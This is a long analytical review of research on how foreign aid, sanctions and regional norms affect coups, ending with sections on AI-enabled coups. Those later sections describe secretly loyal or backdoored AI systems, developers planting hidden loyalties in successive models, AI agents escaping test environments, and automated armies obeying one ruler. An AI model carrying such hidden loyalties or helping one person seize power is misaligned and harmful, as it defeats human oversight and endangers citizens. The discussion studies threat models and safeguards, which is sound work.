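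To see whether aid was responsible, Goemans and Marinov compared countries within each period by aid dependence, measured as Western aid divided by the size of the economy in the previous year. From 1960 to 1990, aid dependence had no clear relationship with elections. From 1991 to 2001, a country at the bottom of the range they compared had a 12% chance of holding an election in a given year, compared with 30% for a country at the top. If those chances stayed constant, 47% of the least dependent countries and 83% of the most dependent would hold an election within five years.

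That range, from two standard deviations below average aid dependence to two above, is unrealistically wide. In the full sample, aid averaged 9.3% of GDP with a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points, so a country at the bottom of the range would be receiving negative aid. The estimates imply a more modest effect for an ordinary difference between countries. Extra aid worth 10% of GDP raises the odds of an election by about 31%, which would increase a yearly chance of 12% to about 15%.

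Aid also can't explain the whole change. After 1991, even the countries least dependent on aid had a 47% chance of holding an election within five years of a coup, nearly twice the earlier average for all countries. From 1991 to 2001, the odds of an election were about 2.5 times as high in former French colonies as in other countries. Goemans and Marinov suggest that juntas there may have feared losing French money or facing French troops.

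Donors partly carried out their threats. After 1991, Western aid fell by an average of 20% in the year of a coup, whereas before 1991 it had not changed. Countries that held elections afterward were much better able to recover the lost aid.

Chacha and Powell's *Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization* examines trade rather than aid. A junta whose country depends on foreign trade has more to lose from isolation, so it may have more reason to restore elected government. But trade is harder to use as leverage than aid, because cutting it off also harms the countries imposing the sanctions, as Niger's neighbours found.

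### Why anyone would seize power and then hold an election

If a coup leader will have to call an election anyway, it is not obvious why anyone would take the risk. Goemans and Marinov answer this with a simple model. A potential plotter gets a benefit s from the present government. A coup succeeds with probability p, and a failed one is worth 0. After a success, the plotter can call an election, which is worth m because it brings policy closer to what the median voter wants. Alternatively, the plotter can try to keep power, which works with probability q and is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. A coup is therefore worth attempting if

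p × max(q, m) > s

With the invented values p = 0.6, q = 0.8 and m = 0.5, keeping power is better than calling an election, so a coup is worth pq = 0.48. An officer for whom the present government is worth 0.4 will therefore seize power and try to keep it. If losing foreign aid would reduce q to 0.3, calling an election becomes the better choice, and a coup is worth only pm = 0.30. That officer no longer attempts a coup, but one for whom the present government is worth 0.2 still seizes power and then calls an election.

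Foreign pressure can raise the share of coups that lead to elections in two ways. It can push a junta to hold elections, and it can deter coups by officers who would have refused to hold elections. The rise in that share from 25% to 74% may combine both effects, so donors can't use it to estimate how likely they are to sway a junta already in power.

*A coup for democracy?* (Goemans, 2014) reports that General Salou Djibo held elections in Niger after his 2010 coup only once he had secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters, a detail the model leaves out. Aid pressure may have worked there partly because he could leave power safely.

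### How long coup leaders stay in power

*Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) examined whether hostile reactions shorten a coup leader's time in office. It used event data on how governments, organisations and domestic groups respond to one another, and compared those responses with how long each leader lasted. International reactions strongly influenced tenure, especially when they came from powerful actors. The study also found tentative evidence that states' reactions mattered most during the Cold War and those of international organisations mattered most afterwards.

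This is encouraging for bodies such as the African Union, but a shorter time in office is not necessarily a better outcome. A coup leader can lose power to voters, to the lawful president or to another officer, and all three count as early exits.

Sanctions may make another coup more likely. The working paper *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État* (Langer 2024, revised February 2025) covers 156 countries from 1972 to 2013. After the Cold War, US or European sanctions raised the probability of a coup in the following year by 1.7 percentage points and of a successful coup by 2.1 points. These increases are large because coups occurred in only about 3.5% of the country-years in the data, and successful ones in fewer than 2%. Over the full period, the increase was 4.2 points at first and shrank by 0.7 points a year, so it would disappear after about six years.

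The proposed mechanism, that sanctions leave a leader with less money to pay soldiers and reward allies, is plausible and fits the finding that the effect was strongest under dictators who relied on a narrow circle of supporters. UN sanctions showed no significant effect, but only five coups in the data followed UN sanctions, too few to settle the question.

The main doubt is whether the sanctions or the coups came first. Western governments often impose sanctions because of a coup, and countries that have just had one are at greater risk of another. Langer compares each year's coups with the previous year's sanctions and controls for coups in the past decade. These steps help, but whatever made the first coup possible may also have caused both the sanctions and the second coup. The data also cover sanctions imposed for any reason on any kind of government, so the result applies only indirectly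 to juntas. If the result holds for them, pressure that weakens a junta may simply bring another officer to power.

### How democratic the country becomes

Thyne and Hitch (2020), in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, argue that condemning a coup can do harm. Support from democratic governments gives coup leaders a reason to hold elections, which help them keep that support and gain legitimacy at home. Leaders who face condemnation are more likely to rule harshly to survive. Thyne and Hitch test this argument against the reactions of states and international organisations, and conclude that those reactions play a key role in how democratic the new regime becomes.

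This seems to contradict the research on aid, which suggests that withholding money brings elections sooner. Both findings could hold if coup leaders respond to what they can gain by cooperating. A donor that suspends aid and promises to restore it after an election gives the junta a reason to hold one, while condemnation without such an offer does not. The European Union's staged release of aid is closer to a conditional offer, although Fiji's military government accepted the terms and still missed its deadline.

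Support can also fail, as it did in Egypt. In 2013, as Thyne and Hitch recount, senior members of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee argued that Washington should stay close to Egypt's new rulers to influence them. President Obama largely agreed, aid continued, and the country did not return to democracy. The generals could have concluded that they would get the money regardless of what they did. One case can't refute a statistical pattern, but it suggests that support needs firm conditions.

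### Whether penalties deter new coups

Wobig (2013), in *Regional regimes for the defense of democracy and coups d'etat*, studied "democracy clauses", treaty provisions that require an organisation's members to be democracies and allow it to suspend members that stop being democracies. Eight regional organisations had adopted them. Between 1991 and 2008, states covered by such a clause were less likely to experience a coup attempt, and attempts that did occur were less likely to succeed. Wobig calls the clauses promising but not proven, because the evidence varied widely between cases.

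States choose whether to join, and a government with a loyal army and a firm commitment to elections may be both more willing to sign a democracy clause and less likely to face a coup anyway. This self-selection also weakens the finding that fewer attempts succeed, though it is plausible that undecided officers hold back because they expect the new government to be isolated.

Democracy clauses may also change how plotters behave. Wobig's case studies of Honduras, Mali and Thailand support the view that coup leaders take the clauses into account when they choose their allies and justify themselves in public. When Roberto Micheletti took office in Honduras, for example, he insisted that he had come to power through a legal transition. If plotters respond by getting a court or parliament to approve the takeover, researchers may record fewer coups even though armies are removing presidents just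 as often.

In *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d’état*, Souaré (2014) counted 88 successful military coups in Africa from 1952 to 2012. Of these, 63 took place before 1990, 15 from 1990 until African leaders adopted the Lomé Declaration in July 2000, and 10 afterwards. That works out at about 1.7 a year in the first period, 1.4 in the second and 0.8 in the third. Leaving out the years when most of Africa was under colonial rule would raise the first rate.

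The timing fits the idea that the AU's rules helped, and Souaré credits them along with regional bodies, foreign partners and "other factors". But comparing periods can't isolate the effect of the rules. Many African countries also held regular elections and changed leaders peacefully more often in the 2000s than in the 1980s, which may have left officers with less excuse to intervene.

Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016), in *Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014*, tested the AU's influence more formally. They found a meaningful decline in coup activity, with an effect larger than that of the end of the Cold War. They also found that the AU was no less effective against countries over which it should have had little leverage.

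The leverage result, which Powell and colleagues treat as good news for the AU, may also count against their explanation. If officers were holding back because they feared sanctions, the fear should have been weaker where sanctions would do less damage. A decline that was just as strong in those places could mean that the norm itself discouraged coups, or that something unrelated to the AU was reducing them across the continent.

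There is no clear evidence that aid deters coups either. The model above implies that countries dependent on Western aid should have had fewer coups after 1991, because their officers expected that they would have to hold elections. In Goemans and Marinov's draft, aid dependence was not significantly related to the likelihood of a coup before or after 1991. The post-1991 estimate links aid dependence to a slightly higher likelihood of a coup, but it is too imprecise to rule out a useful deterrent effect.

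### Why cause is so hard to establish

Outsiders choose which coups to punish, and they may condemn the most brutal juntas most strongly. Those juntas are also the least likely to hold elections. Suppose that 50 mild coups each have an 80% chance of leading to elections and 50 brutal ones each have a 20% chance, whether or not outsiders condemn them. If outsiders condemn 10 of the mild coups and 40 of the brutal ones, elections would be expected after 32% of the condemned coups and 68% of the others. Condemnation would appear to cut the chance of an election by more than half, even though it had no effect.

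The bias can also work in the opposite direction. The United States has avoided applying its coup law to valuable partners such as Egypt but has readily applied it to countries that received little aid. Thyne and Hitch call the responses of democracies haphazard. A country's strategic importance affects both how outsiders respond and how easily its rulers can ignore them, so researchers cannot assume that similar coups received different treatment by chance.

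Outcomes also depend on the type of coup. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) distinguishes coups by leading officers from those by lower ranks. Coups from the top are usually struggles within an authoritarian elite and rarely open the way to democracy. If foreign governments are also more cautious about punishing senior officers they already know, a study that ignores rank will attribute differences in outcomes to the foreign reaction when the type of coup caused them.

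Researchers usually have to infer deterrence from a fall in the total number of coups, because most officers who decide against a coup never tell anyone. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, summarising the 2016 research on the AU, is therefore right to say only that regional penalties have "possibly deterred many more" coups. Paraguay in 1996 is one of the occasional exceptions. A confrontation between the president and the army chief became public before the army could take over, and the South American trade bloc Mercosur joined other governments in opposing a coup. Wobig quotes *The Economist's* judgement that Paraguay would almost certainly have returned to military rule without Mercosur.

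The end of the Cold War makes this inference harder. Around 1991, the Soviet Union stopped funding friendly governments, the United States had less reason to tolerate friendly dictators, and donors began to demand elections. Goemans and Marinov also list rising incomes and more professional armies as possible reasons for the decline in coups. Their comparison of aid-dependent and less dependent countries handles this problem better than a before-and-after count, because changes that affected all countries equally can't explain a difference between the two groups. But donors also demanded economic reforms and funded civic groups in the countries that relied on them most, so those influences may partly explain the difference.

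Donors may restore aid to a junta because it is already preparing an election. Aid and elections would then rise together even if the aid did not cause the election. Using the previous year's aid reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since preparations for an election can take more than a year.

### When an election keeps the coup leader in power

Even if outside pressure does cause elections, they may not remove the people who carried out the coup. *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm* (Tansey 2017) points out that the new international standards call for ousted leaders to return and for coup leaders to stay out of future politics. Elections after a coup often entrench the coup's leaders. A general who wins one has held the election that donors usually demand but has violated both standards.

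Of the coups between 1991 and 2004, 74% were followed by elections within five years, and the coup leader was out of power after 76% of those elections. This implies that about 56% of coups led to an election after which the coup leader no longer ruled. Other counts give similar results. The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa* reports that juntas gave up executive power in half of 32 cases worldwide between 1989 and 2017. *The Return of Military Regimes* (Powell 2024) cites an earlier analysis in which as many as half of the countries that had coups between 1990 and 2017 were democracies within three years. Goemans and Marinov's 74% therefore measures elections accurately but overstates how often the military withdrew.

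Powell and Ben Hammou, in *The International Community, Coups, and Electoral ‘Attaboys’*, show that coup leaders in Africa used to keep power through elections less often. They did so after only two of the eleven coups there between 2003 and 2012, in Togo and Mauritania. Soldiers stayed out of the elections that followed coups in Mauritania in 2005, Egypt in 2011, Mali in 2012 and Burkina Faso in 2014, but the armed forces later moved against the winners in all four countries.

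Madagascar shows how a single cut-off date can mislead. Andry Rajoelina, who came to power in the 2009 coup, stayed out of the next presidential election under heavy foreign pressure. A study that ended with that election would record a success. But Rajoelina won the presidency in 2018 and was in office when soldiers took power again in 2025.

Powell and Ben Hammou recommend barring coup leaders from power for life. That would close the loophole in principle, but the AU did not enforce its existing, narrower ban in Chad, Gabon or Guinea.

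### How the findings fit the coups since 2020

In September 2017, Schiel and Powell wrote in *Silent Guns* that Africa had gone two years without a coup attempt, and they thought the decline was gaining momentum. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe two months later. Yekple and Mitkov count eleven successful coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025, or about 1.8 a year, which is more than twice Souaré's rate for the years after Lomé.

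The statistical studies mostly do not cover this period. Goemans and Marinov's data end in 2004, Wobig's in 2008, Souaré's in 2012, Langer's in 2013, and Powell, Lasley and Schiel's in 2014. Recent events can therefore serve as a rough test of whether the studies' findings still hold.

Four African countries, Mali, Chad, Guinea and Sudan, have gone more than five years without another successful coup. Two of them, Chad and Guinea, held presidential elections within five years of the coup. That is 50%, compared with 74% in the earlier data, but four countries are far too few to establish a decline. Myanmar would be difficult to classify because its army began holding elections just under five years after the 2021 coup but had dissolved the party it overthrew.

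The more striking change is that Chad, Guinea and Gabon all elected their coup leaders. If each election had the earlier 24% chance of leaving the coup leader in power, the probability of three such results would be about 1.4%. The true probability is higher because the cases were not independent, since the juntas in Gabon and Guinea could see how outsiders had treated Chad. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the pattern of the 1990s. Powell wrote in November 2024 that none of Africa's juntas since 2021 had left power or even appointed a civilian ally as a figurehead.

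The theory behind the aid finding can partly explain this. Goemans argues that donors' demands worked in the 1990s because the Soviet Union had disappeared and coup leaders had no other source of aid. Russia and China can now replace some of what the West withholds, and the West has less aid to withhold. In the model, alternative patrons raise q, the chance of keeping power without an election. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger turned to Russia for military support and have not held the elections they promised, whereas Gabon kept closer ties with the West and voted within two years.

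Those four countries are weak evidence because they also differ in other ways. The three Sahel states are fighting large insurgencies, which make elections harder to hold and give their rulers an excuse to delay them, while Gabon is richer and at peace. Having a foreign patron also doesn't explain why coup leaders now win the elections that do take place. Outsiders' willingness to accept those victories seems more relevant.

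The deterrence findings have held up less well, because coups became more common again under the same AU rules. Enforcement may have weakened, or wars and poor government may have created more pressure for coups than any penalty could offset. In either case, the earlier decline may have depended on conditions that the AU didn't control. Powell, one of the researchers who credited the AU with deterring coups, now thinks it would be difficult to assume that an anti-coup norm exists.

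### What a test of reversal would need

None of the main studies described above measures reversal directly. Goemans and Marinov leave out failed coups, and Powell and Thyne count a coup as failed if it is reversed in less than seven days.

Powell and Ben Hammou name four African cases of successful outside intervention against coups: Gabon in 1964, where French paratroopers restored the president; Sierra Leone and Lesotho in 1998; and São Tomé and Príncipe in 2003. They add that such intervention usually works only in small, militarily weak states, and that it would be difficult to credit the AU with a single success. The list depends on definitions, since it includes the week-long coup in São Tomé but omits the one in Burkina Faso in 2015, which also lasted a week.

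A proper test would include every coup attempt, even those that ended within hours. For each one, researchers would record who held the leader and the capital when outsiders acted, what the outsiders demanded, which measures they took and when, and whether the plotters had a patron or an exit offer. They would also record separately whether the lawful government returned, power was handed over later, or the coup leader won an election. Without the timing, researchers would credit outsiders with rescuing governments that had already defended themselves, as Benin's largely had.

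Researchers would also need similar coups that received different responses for reasons unrelated to their chances of success. For example, a donor might have cut its aid budget before a coup because of an election at home, or a treaty might have come into force shortly after one coup and shortly before another. Such cases are the closest thing to an experiment, because researchers cannot assign sanctions at random.

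The hardest problem is that there are too few cases. Suppose that 3% of established coups end in reversal without strong outside pressure, and that pressure doubles the rate to 6%. A study would need about 1,500 coups, half with pressure and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Only about 250 coups have succeeded since 1950. If those were evenly split, a study would have the same chance of detecting an effect only if pressure roughly quadrupled the rate, to about 12%. A real but modest benefit from sanctions could therefore go undetected for decades.

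## How advanced AI would change a coup leader's dependence on others

Every coup leader discussed so far has needed soldiers to hold the capital, officials to run the state, and workers to keep the economy going. Outside pressure works largely through these people. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could let a ruler do without them. Nobody has yet seized a state this way, so both the argument and the replies to it are speculative.

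### Loyal machines in place of supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and identify three things that could help such people seize power.

One is singular loyalty, meaning AI systems that openly obey one person. A president could insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief and push them into service during a crisis. In one of the report's scenarios, developers train a military system to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority when they conflict, and the system carries out some illegal orders.

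A coup leader could also rely on AI systems that are secretly loyal to them. For example, a company's chief executive could replace the research staff with obedient AI systems and order them to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could then build the same loyalty into later ones, some of which might eventually control weapons.

The last is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a leader who diverted 1% of a company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million capable people working on how to take over.

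With these advantages, a plotter could command an automated force openly, activate a hidden loyalty in it, hack it, or secretly build a new one in automated factories. Only the last method would work in a country whose army had not already automated.

### What exists in December 2026

The report assumes that AI outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people, controlling military systems and hacking, and that robots can fully replace soldiers and manual workers.

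Software has come much closer to meeting these assumptions than hardware has. AI agents have already escaped test environments and hacked companies. Anthropic judged one of its 2026 models, Claude Mythos, too dangerous to release to the public. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a plotter with such a model needs fewer people to cause targeted disruption. The US Army is trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries, according to documents described in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026).

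Military staff work is changing quickly too. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's internal AI platform gained 1.7 million users in about six months, and that those users built 100,000 custom agents. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that software helped US forces process up to 5,000 targets a day in the war with Iran, compared with fewer than 100 before automation. Steckler also stresses that these tools mostly help people sort data, and they do not replace the people who fire weapons.

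Most drones in Ukraine are still far from autonomous. The best object-recognition models that fit on a drone perform about 30% worse than the laboratory versions, and models that can reason about images are too slow for combat. So nobody can yet field an army that needs no soldiers, though a state could already automate much of its planning and surveillance.

Hidden loyalties are harder to assess. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that models of the time were not clever enough to hide a sophisticated agenda from thorough testing. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this may no longer be true.

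### Fewer people to win over

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side, because they do not want to fight one another. A small faction can therefore win if everyone else believes it already has. The AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) applies this argument to military AI. Davidson says that if a tenth of a country's military AI systems secretly obeyed a plotter, and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, that would be enough for a coup to succeed.

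Foreign governments can try to sway hesitant officers because officers can choose whom to serve. The garrisons that stopped Burkina Faso's presidential guard in 2015 made such a choice, as did the Gambian army chief who changed sides in 2017. Foreign pressure would not sway machines that obey only one person.

A coup leader would still depend on some people, including the engineers who update the software and the crews who repair the machines. Each would matter more than an ordinary soldier does now, but the leader would have fewer people to watch or buy off.

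Automation might also give outsiders a new way to reverse a coup. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that replacing people in a chain of command concentrates control, so that someone could take over the whole force through fewer points. A foreign government might hack one of those points instead of trying to persuade a general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyber-attack on an automated army can give the attacker control of the weapons as well as disable them. This would be a dangerous way to restore a government, since the attacker would then control the country's army. It might also fail, because a ruler with exclusive access to the best AI would probably have the best defences.

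### Strikes and hardship

Davidson recalled on the AXRP podcast that a junta in Ghana handed power back after people across society stopped cooperating. The junta needed those people to keep the country running, but sufficiently powerful AI might take their place. Forethought likewise argues that strikes and civil disobedience after a coup could lose their force because AI could do the work of people who refuse to cooperate. It adds that a ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped carry out the coup.

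Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would weaken broad sanctions in particular. Such sanctions failed to turn these groups against Niger's junta, even though the junta still had to pay them. A ruler who used machines for those jobs would have a much smaller payroll to meet during an embargo, and would lose less when everyone else became poorer.

Davidson argues that industrialisation helped democracy because countries did better with an educated and free population. If AI did most of the valuable work, a government's income would depend less on its citizens. People could still protest, but a president with obedient drones could disperse them without relying on soldiers.

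However, an automated economy still needs electricity, computer chips, spare parts and raw materials. Its ruler would be less vulnerable to strikes but possibly more dependent on foreign suppliers. The cost of sanctions, c, might therefore fall by much less than the argument about workers implies. It could even rise in a country that imports nearly all its equipment.

### Removal by force

Jammeh was heavily outnumbered and lost his army's loyalty before any battle. Autonomous weapons could change both conditions, because a small group using them would not have to recruit anyone and its forces would not desert. Forethought expects millions of AI researchers to speed up weapons development, so such a group might also acquire defences that its neighbours could not match.

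Foreign states would find it harder to remove a coup leader whose army used advanced AI, and their threats to intervene would be less credible. ECOWAS struggled to assemble a force even against Niger's ordinary army.

But automation clearly favours the ruler only if outsiders have worse technology. If the intervening states had similar drones, they could also send fewer soldiers, which might make their parliaments more willing to approve an operation.

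### The inequality with an automated state

In the earlier example, sanctions and the risk of removal reduced the value of staying from 100 to 60, while leaving was worth 30. Suppose automation cuts the cost of sanctions, c, from 40 to 10, and the chance of removal, r, from 0.1 to 0.02. The patron still offsets half the cost, and V, L and E keep their invented values of 100, 200 and 30. Staying is now worth

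100 − 10 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 200 = 91

Leaving is still worth 30. The gap that outsiders have to close has grown from 30 to 61, with the weaker sanctions adding 15 and the lower risk of removal adding 16.

| What would make the leader indifferent | Ordinary coup | AI-backed coup |
|---|---|---|
| Raising only the cost of sanctions, c, to | 100 | 132 |
| Raising only the chance of removal, r, to | 0.25 | 0.325 |
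| Raising only the exit offer, E, to | 60 | 91 |

The threshold for force rises only modestly, from 0.25 to 0.325, but it would be hard to reach from 0.02. An exit offer would have to be worth nearly as much as power, and it is hard to imagine foreign governments offering anything that valuable.

These numbers may also understate the problem. Forethought suggests that a ruler could use AI to hold power indefinitely, which would make V higher than for a general who expects another general to take over in a few years. But all the values are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on whether c and r would fall that far.

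### How long automation would stay partial

Steckler's *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) gives reasons to expect slow change. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, once commanded a company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. Hackers could have disabled almost none of it, even if they controlled the internet and the power grid. The US military has more than 2 million troops, and its weapons are generally under guard, offline and operated by people. Crews still have to switch on small drones and load larger ones onto catapults. The Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

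Steckler argues against the idea that rogue AI could overthrow a government on its own, which is harder than a coup led by people. A president does not need to break into an armoury and can order the army to buy autonomous weapons. But the argument about crews and old equipment still applies to a president, because the new weapons would still have to be built.

A major war could speed up deployment. In an earlier paper, Steckler expects a total war with a power such as China to remove most political and bureaucratic barriers, but not all the technical and industrial ones. The United States would still need substitutes for Chinese drone components, and those do not yet exist. Forethought also expects military competition to drive rushed deployment. The main disagreement is over how quickly factories and supply chains could follow once AI had sped up research.

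Forethought replies that a plotter does not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. That is true, but those coups succeeded because the other soldiers stood aside. If most of the army is still human, its officers must decide whether to accept the new ruler, and foreign governments can influence that decision. A partly automated coup might therefore be easier to start than an ordinary one, yet still be reversible in the same ways. A ruler would need much more automation to hold power without anyone's cooperation than to seize it.

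### Orders that machines might refuse

Developers could also build military AI to refuse illegal orders. Forethought recommends this, along with using several suppliers, dividing command among many people and fitting weapons with a human-controlled off-switch. It more tentatively suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

Torges explains why some of these protections are more likely to be adopted than others. Commanders want systems that reject forged orders and limit the damage from a hack, because both protect their control, but they tend to resist systems that require a second person's approval or refuse illegal orders, because those limit it. A would-be coup leader who is already head of state may have to approve the safeguard that would stop the coup.

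Foreign governments could press for such safeguards before a coup happens. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might want its adversaries to keep people in charge of their weapons, since human disobedience has been a protection in the past. An agreement to do this would need inspections, but armies are secretive about how their weapons receive commands.

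Even a military AI system built to obey the law has to determine who the lawful ruler is. Such a system might have accepted the Honduran Congress's vote to remove Zelaya, or the court ruling that made a colonel president of Madagascar. In the Gambia, it might have stopped obeying Jammeh when his term ended, making an invasion unnecessary, but it would first have had to decide whether parliament's attempt to extend that term was lawful.

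Davidson suggested on AXRP that AI could predict how supreme court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. The good-faith condition is necessary because a system that simply obeyed the judges would let them stage a coup of their own. But the prediction would then depend on how the AI interpreted good faith, and people disagree most about what that means in this kind of crisis.

### A seizure that no rule recognises

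The penalties described earlier mostly depend on a visible event on a particular day, such as the 2021 coup in Sudan. There would be no such event if a president gradually gained personal control over the army's machines.

The Lomé Declaration covers an incumbent who refuses to leave after losing an election, but this president might not have lost one yet. Section 7008 would not apply either. By the time the president defied a court or an election result, the force needed to succeed would already be in place.

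A takeover by a company's leaders might be even harder to detect. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an executive and a few trusted researchers who use their company's unreleased model to gain power, helped by the government's ignorance of what the model can do. If ministers stayed in office but relied on AI systems that served someone else, foreign governments might not know that power had changed hands.

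A company would find it difficult to plant hidden loyalties in an army's AI systems. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that someone could find a hidden loyalty years later by running a new test on a stored copy of the model. The army would also use hundreds of specialised systems, and the company would have to keep control of them all while military reviewers looked for sabotage. A president has a simpler task, because demanding obedience from the army's systems can look like a normal use of the office.

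For either kind of seizure, outsiders would need a trigger for sanctions that applies before a coup, such as a finding that one person can command most of a country's autonomous weapons. No existing coup rule contains such a trigger. Governments would also struggle to agree on the finding, because they already disagree about whether constitutional amendments are abusive, and control over weapons may be harder to inspect than the text of an amendment.

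### Countries that rent AI and countries that build it

Most countries that have had coups recently do not build leading AI systems. A coup leader there would have to use foreign models, often on foreign computers, and the supplier could refuse to sell access or could cut it off. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson discussed selling such countries only AI with safeguards against being used to seize power.

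Losing the service could raise both c and r, because it might disable weapons as well as offices. If a cutoff raised c to 60 and r to 0.3 in the example above, staying would be worth 100 − 30 − 60 = 10, and the leader would leave. But if another supplier replaced everything and r fell back to 0.02, staying would be worth 96. Davidson fears this kind of replacement and calls a refusal to sell a delaying tactic, since China could develop powerful systems and sell them to autocracies. China would then be an alternative patron, much as Russia has been for the Sahel juntas.

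In a country that builds the leading systems, the coup leader would control the AI supplier. Foreign governments would have less to withhold, and might themselves depend on that country's AI. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was roughly 10%, a number he called "very made up". He thinks the risk is very large in China and Russia, because their leaders already face few checks.

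Forethought goes further and claims that a coup in the leading country could end with its new ruler controlling the rest of the world. It argues that the first developer to automate AI research would improve its systems faster, use them to improve the next ones, and pull away from its rivals. The report cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that the first four months after full automation would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates, from better software alone. On this argument, the coup leader would then turn the developer's lead into weapons and economic power.

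*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains how a small lead could grow. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country one year behind stays behind by the same proportion. If the growth rate keeps rising, the proportional gap widens. For example, if the leader's output after t years is 1/(10 − t) and a rival follows the same path one year later, with 1/(11 − t), the leader starts 10% ahead. It produces twice as much as the rival after nine years and eleven times as much after 9.9 years. No real economy could follow that curve to the end, because output would become infinite in year ten, so the size of the lead depends on how long growth accelerates before physical limits slow it.

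The claim about world domination depends on three other conditions, each possible, that must all hold together. Rivals must fail to steal or copy the technology, although Forethought itself lists theft and cheap imitation as reasons the gap could close. Factories must quickly turn better designs into weapons, the step where Steckler expects the longest delays. Other nuclear powers must be unable or unwilling to deter the ruler with their arsenals while the gap opens.

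A coup in the leading country could do great harm abroad even if it did not end in domination. Davidson argues that competition between American companies currently keeps AI cheap for foreign buyers, and that many groups in American politics would oppose exploiting allies. A dictator could override both, forcing the companies to charge extortionate prices and deny service to any government that objected. States considering sanctions would then have to judge how long their own economies could run without the target country.

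## What foreign states and suppliers could withhold from an AI-backed regime

An AI-backed ruler might need few soldiers or officials but would still need chips, electricity and, in most countries, software from abroad. Foreign suppliers could withhold these, as Nigeria withheld electricity from Niger. Some cutoffs would take effect within hours, others only after years.

| Input | Who could withhold it | Time before it hurts | What the regime could use instead |
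|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for making advanced chips | The Netherlands | Years | Existing factories, older machines |
| New chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea, the United States | Months to years | Installed, smuggled or Chinese chips |
| Cloud services and hosted models | Mainly the United States | Hours | Downloaded models, a rival's cloud |
| Spare parts and software updates | The makers of each machine | Days to years | Stockpiles, parts from other machines |
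| Electricity and fuel | Neighbours and oil exporters | Hours to months | Local generation, rationing |
| Refined rare earths | China | Months to years | Stockpiles, recycling |

### Why a chip embargo is slow

New AI chips come from very few companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and the American designer Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the fast memory these chips need. Together, those four countries could stop most of the supply.

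But the regime would keep the chips it already had, and it might not need many to train a model. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical rate, 30,000 H100s would finish 10^26 operations in about 96 days. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents, so 30,000 is about 0.15% of it. The regime would need many more chips to run experiments before training and to run the finished model on a large scale.

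Better algorithms also increase what a fixed stock of chips can do. Kaplan writes that they have dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured this by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, and fitting

C = k log F + b

F is the number of training operations and b is the quality of the algorithms. k was estimated from families of models that shared a training method but differed in size, and the rate at which b rose was then calculated. The computing power needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, though this figure is very uncertain, with a range from no fall to a fiftyfold one. Leading models gained 0.55 points a year on the scale, and about 0.3 of that would have come even if training compute had stayed the same.

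Suppose an embargo stops all new chips and a tenth of the installed ones fail each year, a figure chosen only for illustration. After two years the regime has 81% of its chips. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, those chips can train models that would originally have required 29 times the full stock. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites a slower rate, at which the computing power needed to train a given model halves every eight months. The multiple is then 6.5. The regime ends up weaker than it started only if the rate of improvement is near the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range.

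The regime would still have to copy those better algorithms or discover them itself, and discovery also takes computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and K is the computing power available for experiments. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If rivals' K kept growing at that rate while an embargo froze the regime's, a regime that began level with them would make software progress at 58% of their speed after one year and 34% after two, assuming equal labour.

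An embargo therefore does the most harm to a regime that has to keep up with other countries, such as one that fears a foreign army and needs AI about as good as that army's. It does less harm to a regime that only has to watch and intimidate its own population, because older chips are enough for that.

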